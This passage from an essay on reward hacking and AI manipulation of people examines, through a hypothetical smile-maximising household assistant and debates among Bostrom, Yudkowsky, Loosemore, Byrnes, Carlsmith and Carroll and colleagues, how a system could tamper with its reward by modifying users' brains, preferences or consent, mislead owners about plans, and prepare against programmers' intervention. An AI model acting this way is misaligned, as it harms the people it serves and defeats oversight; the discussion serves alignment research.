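Instead of listing methods, the designers could ban modifying people altogether. Skalse and colleagues observe that a reward function could in principle prohibit every form of tampering if the effects of tampering show up in the state, the description of the world that the reward depends on. For the household assistant, that description would have to record whatever separates a forbidden influence from a permitted one. Recording whether the owner's brain has changed wouldn't be enough, because every conversation changes the brain.

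A rule could draw the line by the physical means used, forbidding electricity, drugs and implants but permitting words and pictures. This would have allowed the chatbots that gave Chan and colleagues' participants false memories, since they used only words, and it would allow the advertising campaign for heroin. It would also forbid some things that people want. For example, someone in low spirits might ask for the electrically forced smiles described in Scientific American's *Forcing a Smile Using Electrical Stimulation Can Boost Your Mood*.

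Limiting the size of the change, whatever causes it, would also leave gaps, because small changes can be enough to affect the reward. The half-second smile that affected how people judged faces was weak because the researchers had turned down the voltage, according to Medical Xpress (2024). A smile detector needs only a slight movement of the mouth. Large changes, meanwhile, are often the purpose of a service, as when a student learns Spanish over five years or a patient recovers from depression. A limit low enough to prevent the brief smile would also rule out the Spanish lessons. Adding up small changes over time wouldn't help, because the effects of lessons add up too.

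A rule about causal routes leaves a gap, though it looks more promising because it resembles the reason for objecting. Suppose the rule lets the assistant raise the smile count only by changing the state of the home. The assistant could then fill the flat with laughing gas, because the air is part of the home. The owner would breathe the gas, feel content and smile.

The rule could require the influence to pass through the owner's judgement, which would exclude the gas. It would still allow misleading questions, because she thinks about them before answering, even though she afterwards remembers something that didn't happen. The rule would also exclude a general anaesthetic before an operation, which bypasses her judgement, so it needs an exception for treatments she has agreed to. The assistant could then try to get her to agree, as the AI in the heroin story does when it turns to advertising.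 Another clause could void any agreement that the assistant had influenced, but then the assistant couldn't tell her about a useful treatment without voiding her agreement to it. Engineers might improve these rules, but they would also have to decide whose values determine which influence is legitimate.

A reader's comment in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, defends a simpler approach, which is to tell the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or in any way preventing the world from going on as usual. The comment argues that any perverse method would break that last condition, and that a machine unable to understand the condition couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. The argument is persuasive for paperclips because making ten of them hardly affects anyone. But the assistant's job is to give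 its owner a better evening than she would otherwise have had, so requiring her evening to go on "as usual" would forbid the assistant's help as well as the abuse.

Arbital recommends reversing the default, so that the system may use only strategies that people have actively approved. If people forget to list a strategy, the owner then loses a useful service instead of being exposed to an injury. But everything within an approved category still has to be safe. Any useful assistant needs permission to talk to its owner, for example, and talking includes asking misleading questions.

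### Letting the user's reactions correct the reward

Silver and Sutton rely on users' concern to correct the reward, rather than on a complete rulebook. In a podcast interview, Silver applied this to the story of a machine that covers the world in paperclips. As soon as the paperclips caused distress, he said, a system whose overall goal was human well-being would choose a different combination of signals.

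Byrnes disagrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that if the reward depends on signals of distress and happiness, the system could get more reward by "forcing or modifying the humans" to give the signals it needs. The plan's fitness example has the same fault, because a system could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase recorded sleep, or force the user to exercise forever under threat of death.

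User feedback would correct some of these hacks. If an AI system raises a user's step count by putting the step counter in a paint shaker, the user can see the problem and complain, and the reward function can give steps less weight. This works because the hack doesn't change the user's opinion. If the system gives the user a drug that makes them placid, they won't complain, so their feedback won't correct the hack.

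Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to reply that their design has two levels. He pictures the upper level as a small learning system, driven by "good" and "bad" buttons, that sets the weights on perhaps 100 signals, such as body mass index or company profits, though he admits they may have something else in mind. He calls the range of possible settings a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every possible setting leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

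He doesn't show that every setting is dangerous. He supports the claim with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function that someone writes down, and he thinks a safe one probably exists. A narrower criticism doesn't depend on that claim. The user's reactions set the weights, whatever they are, so a system could gain by changing the user. How much it would gain depends on how it plans. If it treats the present weights as permanent, it has no reason to change the user's opinion to get new ones, although it could still cheat on the heart rate. But Silver and Sutton's footnote allows for treating user feedback as the overall objective, and a system with that objective would gain directly from changing the user's feedback.

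### Where bans and repairs can work

Bans need to hold only for the options a system really has. A smile counter connected only to a light switch can't implant electrodes, and an engineer could check everything it can do. The brain stimulators already in use are closer to this than to Bostrom's machine, because clinicians fix the site and limit the current. This defense of bans is strong for devices with few settings, and the coverage condition explains why, since someone can inspect all of A when it is small. The defense is much weaker for a chatbot, which can send too many possible messages to check. Williams and colleagues' model got around a filter using text alone. The defense also has to be made again whenever the system gets a new tool.

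Designers can also revise a reward after it fails. Byrnes describes the usual practice as training the system, watching it, switching it off if it misbehaves, changing something and trying again. He thinks this works well today and will for a while. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the repair more systematic by using people's preferences to correct a reward function that an engineer wrote by hand. Its proof that the repaired function isn't hackable covers only two policies, the best one under the repaired function and a reference policy.

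Revision works only if somebody notices the failure and the damage can be undone. OpenAI's flattering update met both conditions well enough for the company to withdraw it within days. A person with an altered memory may see nothing to report, and restoring the previous software won't restore the memory. Byrnes adds that a sufficiently capable planner would prepare for the programmers' intervention as it would for any other obstacle. He also fears that designers would train away early warnings, such as clumsy attempts at concealment, and believe they had solved the problem.

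In a comment on Arbital's article, Paul Christiano agreed that maximising a goal minus a few ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so he doubted that sensible developers would ever build such a system. He saw the argument as a reason to abandon explicitly defined goals, and he and the article's author struggled to find a clear disagreement. Developers of language models do use patches, however, including filters and extra safety examples. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still urges them to move beyond "ad-hoc behavioral patches". Among other remedies, it describes methods that keep updating the evaluator as the system learns, so that the system can't keep exploiting the blind spots of a fixed one.

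In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong proposes that an AI system learn from the patches, or prohibitions, that its designers add. For example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the designers add a ban each time. Under Armstrong's proposal, the robot would treat each ban as an example and infer that the designers want to stop it from breaking any vase. He hopes a system could generalize much further. From bans on vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people, it might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether enough varied examples would produce that understanding.

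One reader is optimistic because neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two rules that fit their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another points out that the simpler rule is sometimes the wrong one. When people deliver a reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest explanation of everything the system has seen.

Learned patches are therefore most likely to work when the forbidden cases share an obvious feature and the designers can recognise every failure. Results from language models are discouraging for harder cases, because the safety examples that Williams and colleagues added to the training data did little to stop their therapy chatbot from encouraging harm. Patches about people are also harder to teach than patches about vases. A broken vase is broken whatever anyone thinks, but if the designers learn about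 failures from the owner's complaints, the examples may teach the system to avoid complaints. Armstrong worries that a system might draw the lesson "Manipulate the human", and if it succeeded, the designers would get no further examples to correct it with.

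## Whether an intelligent system would see what was meant

Bostrom's machine and the heroin-dispensing AI can seem both brilliant and obtuse. A system that could rewire a person's brain would have to understand people very well, so surely it would also understand that people who asked it for happiness didn't want electrodes in their brains.

### The smiling face and the tiny smiley

This objection goes back to a dispute about Hibbard's plan to build a fixed recogniser of human happiness into machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the plan in a book chapter circulated as a draft in 2006 and published in 2008. He imagined engineers training a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones and making its output the machine's goal. The network might also count a molecule-sized picture of a smiley-face as a smile, and a powerful enough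 machine might then fill the galaxy with such pictures. In a passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky adds that the machine would appear to work well until it became smarter than its programmers.

In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this contradictory. The machine was supposed to be clever enough to control the galaxy but "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face". He wrote that even simple networks could learn the difference. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* quotes another reply, in which Hibbard said that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person. In an email to Yudkowsky, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard complained that the examples were primitive systems that "fail trivially" and didn't demonstrate a general problem. Yudkowsky thought the problem applied to learning from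 labelled examples and rewards in general, and that a defender could always appeal to some unspecified better algorithm.

Hibbard has a good case about the tiny pictures, since engineers could include them among the training examples. Yudkowsky answered in 2011 that even a million examples might not exclude every picture a machine could devise. But the contradiction disappears if the machine's recogniser and planner are separate. Hibbard's recogniser stays fixed while the planner keeps learning, so the planner could learn exactly how a smiley differs from a face and also that the recogniser gives both the same score.

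Hibbard defended reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. That defence weakens his argument here, because if the two are separate, a cleverer choice of means won't correct a mistake in the motives.

A more accurate recogniser would do even less to prevent direct modification, because a smile forced by an electric current still appears on a real human face. A very good recogniser might learn to spot forced smiles, but Fried's teenage patient was truly amused, so her smile wasn't false in that sense.

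### The golem genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) generalized Yudkowsky's side of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, whatever the goals are. They prefer "machine superoptimizer" to "superintelligence" because people who admire intelligence tend to assume that it comes with other good qualities, such as honesty.

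They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and then enforce them throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told. One golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie is extremely powerful and takes its instructions literally, so any flaw in the principles could have enormous effects.

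Suppose the genie's principle is to satisfy as many human desires as possible. It could build a world that suited people as they are, or rewire them to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm think rewiring would probably satisfy more desires. One person's desires often contradict each other, and satisfying one person can mean frustrating another, so no world could satisfy everyone as they are, but the genie could give people new desires that didn't conflict.

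They say they don't have today's reinforcement learning systems in mind, since such a system might take over its own reward signal. Their genie has a goal about the state of the world. Designers who replaced the smile count with a goal about people's desires would therefore still face the problem if the system could change those desires.

### A machine that knows it can be wrong

Loosemore, writing at Wells College in 2014, thought such scenarios were incoherent because they suppose both that a machine is intelligent enough to be unstoppable and that it believes benevolence could mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed rewiring everyone to be happy in bottles.

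His stronger argument is that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities contain errors and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. If its programmers told it that the plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip came from a design error, it would have good grounds to believe them. Loosemore argues that the scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care". He calls the assumption behind that reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, meaning that the machine can't consider that its own reasoning may be wrong.

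A longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, points out that real developers "put sanity checks into their systems all the time". Loosemore favours designs in which many weak constraints jointly determine each decision, so that no single badly worded goal can control it. He thinks people work this way, and notes that there are about seven billion of them but no working examples of a general machine built on pure logic. He expects that a logical machine would notice the contradiction in its design and redesign itself to be safer.

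But a machine can doubt its beliefs without doubting its goal. The household assistant may be unsure whether a current would produce a smile that the camera counts, and may test it to find out. If the engineer protests that he never wanted forced smiles, the assistant learns that he didn't want them, but its reward is still the share of frames with a smile. In a discussion of Loosemore's section *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader replied that Yudkowsky's machine would understand the protests, but that nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want. The slogan for this reply is "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Similarly, a tax adviser who exploits a loophole may understand what the legislature intended better than most voters do.

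Loosemore's argument does work if the machine treats its stated goal as a guess about something else. Take the earlier invented figures, 3.5 for honest housework and 8.4 for forced smiles, as the values if smiles are really what matters. If the owner's contentment is what matters, suppose that the housework is still worth 3.5 but the forced smiles are worth −50. Let p be the probability that the assistant assigns to contentment. The expected value of forcing smiles is then

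8.4(1 − p) − 50p = 8.4 − 58.4p,

which is greater than 3.5 only if p is below about 0.08. An assistant that gave even a 10 percent chance to having misunderstood its goal would do the housework. An assistant that simply maximises the smile count never uses p, however certain it is that the engineer made a mistake.

Telling the machine to do whatever its makers really meant may not solve the problem, because they have to write or train that instruction into an early version, which may not yet understand them. If their definition of "what we meant" is slightly wrong, a later version may see the error and still follow the definition. Yudkowsky warned in 2011 against picturing an AI as a ghost in the machine that receives its code as instructions and can decide to reinterpret them. Whatever rereads the code is itself part of the program, so somebody has to design it.

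### Asking the programmers first

Loosemore replies that a program can check itself without a ghost in the machine. Part of it, which he calls the checking code, could compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check "an extremely good idea", but he also warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore then asks why a machine that is supposed to check with the programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before asking permission.

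The answer depends on the rule that the programmers wrote. They might have chosen either of these:

- Approval score: choose the action that will lead to the most approval from the programmers.
- Permission rule: take no action unless the programmers have already approved it.

Suppose the machine can either correct its code as the programmers ask, and get a rating of 7 out of 10, or rewire the programmers, and get a 10. Under the approval score, it rewires them. Loosemore's question doesn't apply here, because the rule doesn't require the machine to ask first, so it hasn't skipped a check. The rule only requires it to end up with a high rating, which rewiring achieves.

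Under the permission rule, Loosemore's question is decisive. The machine may choose only from actions that the programmers have already approved, whatever reward it expects from other actions. Rewiring the programmers is itself an action, so they must approve it before the machine begins. The programmers as they are now would say no, and any approval they gave after being rewired would come too late.

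Yudkowsky's warning is about an approval score, and Loosemore answers it as though it were about a permission rule. He accuses Yudkowsky of quietly assuming that efficiency overrides everything else, and says that reordering the machine's directives would remove the problem. But an approval score needs no separate directive about efficiency, because the instruction to maximise approval already favours rewiring people. Loosemore's repair works because putting the check above every other goal turns the approval score into a permission rule.

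If the rule were "go ahead unless the programmers object", the machine could satisfy it by preventing the objection. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a similar failure in an imaginary device that steers events towards outcomes its user specifies. The device has a regret button, and it treats any future in which the user presses the button as extremely bad. As she reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills her. She never presses it, so the outcome is excellent by the device's standard. The permission rule avoids this failure because it requires explicit approval, which a dead programmer can't give.

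The permission rule has weaknesses, however. Like Arbital's list of approved strategies, it must leave room for conversation, which can change people. The machine could also describe a plan misleadingly. For example, the household assistant might get its owner's consent to buy a muscle stimulator for her physiotherapy, then use it on her cheeks. If the smile count still sets its reward, the assistant gains from every approval that helps it force a smile. The rule therefore protects the owner only if she knows what she is approving, which requires an honest account of the plan's effects.

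### Whether learning a goal would make a machine ethical

Petersen offers a more hopeful argument. He agrees that programmers can't write down a complex goal in full, and concludes that a superintelligent machine would have to learn its goal. That creates a puzzle. If the machine judges a proposed goal against some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it uses no standard, a change of goal is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

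Petersen answers that people often start with a vague aim and work out what it means. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value human warmth over money, and we think he has made progress. Petersen suggests judging such changes by coherence, meaning how well someone's aims fit with one another and with what they know about the world.

Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen discusses Hortense, an imaginary patient who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but she knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel. To go through with it, she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her goals conflict so badly that she hardly seems to be one person.

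Petersen thinks an intelligent machine would see no sharp line between its future self and its descendants, because software can copy and redesign itself. It would expect its successors to carry on its goals, and should see itself as carrying on its designers' goals. A machine told to make paperclips would consider why its designers wanted them and make useful ones. It would then find no sharp line between its designers and everyone else. Petersen argues that trying to make all these people's goals fit together is very close to ethical reasoning.

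Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, because the argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. He also says that "we would still be in serious trouble" if a machine had a goal simple enough to need no learning, which he thinks is possible. The smile count looks like such a goal, since the program already assigns a number to every hour of video. A frozen reward model is far more complicated, but it also gives a definite score to any input, so the system doesn't have to work out what the score was for.

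It is also doubtful that a machine would adopt its makers' goals just because it understood them. People know that natural selection favoured desires that led to reproduction, yet many use contraception. Even a machine that tried to reconcile everyone's goals could do it by changing those goals, as Muehlhauser and Helm's genie does. Petersen's argument rules out modifying people only if the machine starts from the goals they have now and doesn't count the goals it could give them.

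### Machines instructed in words

Participants in the early dispute mostly imagined programmers translating "happiness" into code. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then instruct them in ordinary words. A model asked to cheer someone up is unlikely to propose paralysing her face, and it can usually explain why that would be a bad idea. This is evidence against the idea that a machine would understand only literal definitions.

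In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats a system's understanding of what was meant as some evidence about its motives. He says models have to learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early in training. Natural selection, by contrast, could never point human desires directly at reproductive success, because early humans had no such concept. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks early understanding makes the motive more likely. He also objects to treating every bad response as evidence that the problem is hard while ignoring the many good responses to unfamiliar requests.

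Byrnes answered this kind of optimism in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He agrees that language models seem fairly nice, and attributes this to imitation. In the main stage of training, models learn to predict the next piece of human text, and they write what they predict, so they imitate the kind and sensible behaviour in that text along with the rest of it. Later training on human feedback mostly selects among habits the model already has, and developers usually keep the model from drifting far from them.

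Byrnes illustrates the importance of imitation with partly made-up figures for a difficult mathematical proof. A model might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof before any training, 0.1 percent after learning to predict text, 1 percent after training on feedback and 30 percent after training on problems with checkable answers. On these figures, learning to predict text multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and all the later training multiplies it by only 300.

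He expects future general AI to work differently, with a coded reward building its behaviour from scratch. Such a system would watch people without absorbing their motives. In his example, an observer watching a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that people who queue get some, but neither fact makes the observer want to join the queue. A system that learned this way could understand people's wishes in detail and use that knowledge only to raise its reward. Stories about literal-minded genies would then be relevant again, because the reward would depend on what the code specified, even if its programmers meant something else.

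Byrnes would object to replacing the code with a network trained on people's judgements. He argues that the judgements can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things". But he doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He believes the human brain produces compassion through something like a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and is trying to find out what they are.

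His forecast depends on a kind of AI that nobody has built, and language models may continue to get most of their abilities from imitation. But the shift he describes is partly a matter of degree. He says concern about language models should grow if training on rewards shapes more of their behaviour, and in 2025 he already cited reports that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

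Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot shows that training on reward can change how a model uses its understanding without removing that understanding. After training, the chatbot could evidently still recognise good advice, but it gave that advice only to users who would reward it for doing so.

### How exact the motives have to be

Many older arguments assumed that designers must get a powerful system's values exactly right. If the system pursues slightly wrong values as hard as it can, the result may be worthless to people. Carlsmith accepts this for systems that try to shape the long-term future, but he thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely and refuse opportunities to act against people.

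The household assistant doesn't need a perfect account of human happiness to cook dinner when its owner asks and refuse to put electrodes on her face. Its reasons for refusing can also differ from a decent person's, as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this with photo-sorting software, which may be reliable enough to use even though carefully altered images can fool it in ways that would never fool a person.

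The risk from an assistant's misjudgements depends on how many plans it considers. Suppose it wrongly accepts a harmful plan once in every 10,000 plans it judges. If it considers only the plan its owner asked for, the risk is 1 in 10,000. If it searches 100,000 plans for the one that produces the most smiles, it will wrongly accept about ten harmful ones, and a plan that forces people to smile may well score higher than any dinner. An error rate that is tolerable in an assistant that carries out requests can therefore be disastrous in one that maximises a count.

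Carlsmith acknowledges that a system with some long-term goals could look for the nearest strategy its scruples permit. Strange motives would also make it harder to predict how a system will behave in a dangerous situation it has never faced. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, and says that developers who have to do so should move quickly to a safer arrangement.

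Byrnes is closer to Carlsmith than to Yudkowsky in thinking that even a superintelligent system could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be one, rather than treating friendship as a rule to get around. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured by how well current models carry good behaviour into unfamiliar situations. Byrnes doubts that this reassurance extends to systems trained without imitation, because nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make them care about people in the same way.

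## When the modified person sincerely approves

A forced smile is easy to object to because the person isn't happy. But if the household assistant stimulated its owner's brain the way Fried and colleagues stimulated their teenage patient's, she would be truly amused and could honestly say so.

The assistant might also change what she wants. Suppose it coaches her for months until she no longer minds a filthy flat and says she is glad of the change. She means it, so her high rating is accurate. If the assistant has wronged her, the reason must be something other than an inaccurate rating.

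### Happiness from an electrode

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little pain. A forced smile adds no pleasure, so they have no reason to welcome it, but they can accept the electrode. If the current makes the owner happier than a clean flat would, for just as long and without side effects, a hedonist should say that she is better off.

J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian philosopher, considered this possibility in 1973 with the experiments on rats in mind. He imagined people working a few hours a week and spending the rest of their time at a switch that stimulated their brains. He wanted to say that people were made for higher things, though he believed they had evolved without a purpose. He argued that calling someone happy, and not merely contented, partly expresses the speaker's own approval of that life.

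A year later, Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person floating in its tank with electrodes on her head might believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse a lifetime in the tank, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only have the experience of it. If he is right, the assistant's owner loses something by getting the feeling of having a clean flat instead of the clean flat she wanted, even if she never notices.

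People may also refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they already have. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along. When he told them nothing about their lives outside, nearly half wanted to stay. This makes people's refusal to enter weaker evidence against hedonism, but it doesn't show that the students cared only about pleasure. Those who chose to stay may have valued the friends and projects they thought they had.

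Even a hedonist would have to check that a stimulated person actually feels pleasure, because behaviour can mislead, as it did with the woman who had an electrode in her thalamus.

### Two sets of ratings

Many people who reject hedonism would say that the owner's approval matters more than her pleasure, but modifying her produces two conflicting judgements. Suppose she currently rates being left alone at 6 per step and being modified at 0, but once modified, she rates the result at 10. The modification takes one step, and she rates each step as it happens.

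Over H steps, leaving her alone earns 6H and modifying her earns

0 + 10(H − 1).

Modifying her earns more total reward from the third step onwards, so an assistant rewarded for approval as it occurs would modify her if it planned at least three steps ahead. Over ten steps, modification earns 90 and leaving her alone earns 60, but the ten modified steps are worth nothing by her original judgement.

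Always trusting the original person's judgement protects the owner, but it would fail a man addicted to opioids who rates treatment at 3 per step and no treatment at 5. If he were treated, he would come to rate treatment at 9. A system that goes by his present judgement will never treat him. A system that counts approval as it occurs will, because ten steps of treatment total 3 + 9 × 9 = 84, compared with 50 without it. Counting approval as it occurs would also lead the system to modify the owner, however.

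These sums are also valid only if a point means the same thing before and after the change. The modification might have made the owner rate more generously without making her more satisfied. If so, her 10 can't simply be added to or compared with her earlier ratings.

### A model of a person who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of such conflicts. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function. They replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in:

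M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states (it had a different meaning in Everitt and colleagues' formula). A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change both. R_θ is the rating that someone in cognitive state θ would give a step, even if she is in a different state when the step happens. The model can therefore represent how the unmodified owner would rate a day that she would spend happily modified.

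In the main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer. If it stops, he returns to normal. Normally, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being influenced at −100, and he would want the system to leave him alone even if he became a believer. As a believer, he rates being left alone at −100 and being influenced at 100. If the reward for each step is Bob's rating at the time, influencing him for three steps yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone yields 30.

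No plan is best by both Bobs' ratings, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous. Someone has to decide whose ratings count before a system can look for the best plan. Their paper compares eight ways to decide.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Often rewards influence over long horizons |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Ignores earlier objections |
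| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can prevent her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts | The people she might have become without the system | Gives up on improving her development and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with no effect on how she develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Rewards quick tricks and can't plan |
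| Privileged reward | One chosen cognitive state | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state she could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Systems that recommend videos or posts come close to using real-time reward when developers train them to maximise clicks over time. For a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward favours influencing the person if the system plans far enough ahead and the changed person's ratings can have a higher long-run average than the original person's. The assistant's owner meets the ratings condition, since the changed owner's ratings can average 10 and the original owner's 6.

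A critic might reply that if Bob truly dreads becoming a believer, he should rate influence so low that no later gain could outweigh it. But the believing Bob could then raise his own ratings until the total favored influence again, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop escalating.

Final reward is even more permissive. Looking back, the modified owner gives a 10 to a single step of modification, so the system doesn't need to plan ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual training of chatbots on human feedback, in which an answer can sway the rater before the rater judges it. The comparison is loose, since a rater normally starts judging the next answer in much the same state of mind.

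Initial reward can lead a system to change people even though their later opinions don't affect the reward. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then rates every step at −10.

The objective can also trap people. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him more of them, and if he recovers, it will draw him back in. Asking him again every so often may not help, because a believer will say he wants to go on believing.

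ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing by the ratings of every cognitive state the person could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ.

Here EU_θ(π) is the total that someone in state θ would expect to give plan π. Among the plans that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one θ without making it worse for another. This rule allows some influence, such as teaching a pupil something she is glad of both before and after she learns it. It also protects the owner, whose original self prefers 6 to 0. But the addicted man's present self prefers 5 to 3, so he can veto his own treatment.

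The two most cautious objectives, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, avoided clearly bad behaviour in all five of the paper's main worked examples, mostly because they led the system to do nothing. If a system can take no action that every version of a person would accept, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build it.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues argue that a better formula is not the answer, using the example of Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she is energised she is glad of it and would want the trainer to nudge her on future tired days too. The ratings are the same as in Bob's case, with 10 and −100 before the change and −100 and 100 after it.

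Many people would side with the ordinary Bob and the energised Diana. A rule based only on the ratings and the effects of actions can't support both judgments, because the two cases are identical in the model. Some people would side with the tired Diana, who may have every right to be left in peace, but they would also be relying on details of the story that aren't in the model.

A fuller description could distinguish the cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's moral preferences shift over time. It distinguishes changes that an AI system should follow from those it may ignore, and argues that developers need to understand what caused a change. A preference that someone formed after deliberating over the relevant information has a better claim to being followed than one they gave without considering it. Engineers can therefore measure how a preference was formed as well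 as the rating, though the assistant may have chosen the information the person considered.

Carroll and colleagues use simple examples that assume the system already knows how each version of the person would rate everything. Real systems would have to learn this from imperfect feedback. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when someone changes.

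### Engineered fanatics and yes-men

When an owner approves, it may at least be worth asking whether she could have disapproved. Stuart Armstrong's note *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes two ways an AI system told to satisfy human preferences could change people to make its job easier. It could turn someone into an engineered fanatic, who wants one particular thing that the system can easily supply, or into a yes-man, who agrees to whatever the system suggests.

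Armstrong first hoped to detect manipulation by making small changes to the system's goal. Suppose the assistant could make its owner care only about slapstick, for a score of 10, or only about polished spoons, for a score of 8. It would choose slapstick. If every score for spoons were doubled, it would make her care only about spoons instead, for a score of 16. The doubling wouldn't change what she ended up wanting if the assistant couldn't influence her. An engineer who simulated both versions would find that her final values depended on an arbitrary choice of scale, a sign that the assistant was manufacturing them.

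This test fails if the assistant turns its owner into someone who agrees to anything. Such an owner is useful to the assistant on either scale, so both versions produce the same person and the engineer sees nothing suspicious.

A yes-man would fail a different test. If she gives a 10 to a clean flat, a filthy flat and a flat full of spoons, her approval is no evidence that any of them is good. The engineer could check for this by asking her to rate bad outcomes that the assistant hadn't proposed. A fanatic would pass, since she has firm opinions and rejects most things. Using both tests would help, but a system could still give a person a strong liking for whatever it already planned to do, along with ordinary opinions about everything else.

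### Sour grapes and vampires

An assistant can change what its owner wants without touching her brain or arguing with her. For example, it could leave the boiler broken all winter until she stopped wanting a warm flat. Jon Elster analysed such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach must be sour. He called these preferences adaptive because people unconsciously fit their wants to what is available. Satisfying them is poor evidence that someone is doing well, since she might want something else if she could have it.

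Adapting one's wants to one's options isn't always a misfortune, though. If a runner injures her knee and comes to love swimming, it would be odd to dismiss her pleasure in it. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are worth pursuing, and that the person's own endorsement separates the good ones from the bad. That test works for the swimmer, but it is less helpful in the case of the cold flat if the assistant has also taught its owner to admire people who live without heating.

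In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul raises a difficulty about the original person's judgement. She imagines people being offered the chance to become vampires. Friends who have done it recommend it, but nobody can know beforehand what it is like, and becoming a vampire changes what one cares about. Paul thinks that having a child can be similar. People facing such a choice can't compare how each life would feel, so the owner's rating of 0 for modification may be partly a guess.

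Still, a person can reasonably turn something down without knowing what it is like, and the reports of those who accepted are suspect if accepting made them enthusiastic. Richard Pettigrew has proposed a way to choose despite the difficulty, which is to take a weighted average of what the present and future selves want. Suppose the modified owner would rate being left alone at 2, and give her ratings a weight of w. Modification then scores better if

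10w > 6(1 − w) + 2w,

which is true when w is above about 0.43. The calculation is easy once someone has chosen w, but the choice of w decides the outcome. Carroll and colleagues add that a system that reconsiders the weights at every decision may fail to follow a consistent plan.

The same dispute appears in work on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any. As Carroll and colleagues recount, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they judge it afterwards. The owner's modification would meet this standard. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that later judgement, and he requires approval both before and after. His requirement rules out her modification, but like ParetoUD it also rules out treatment for the addicted man.

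### Wanting to want something else

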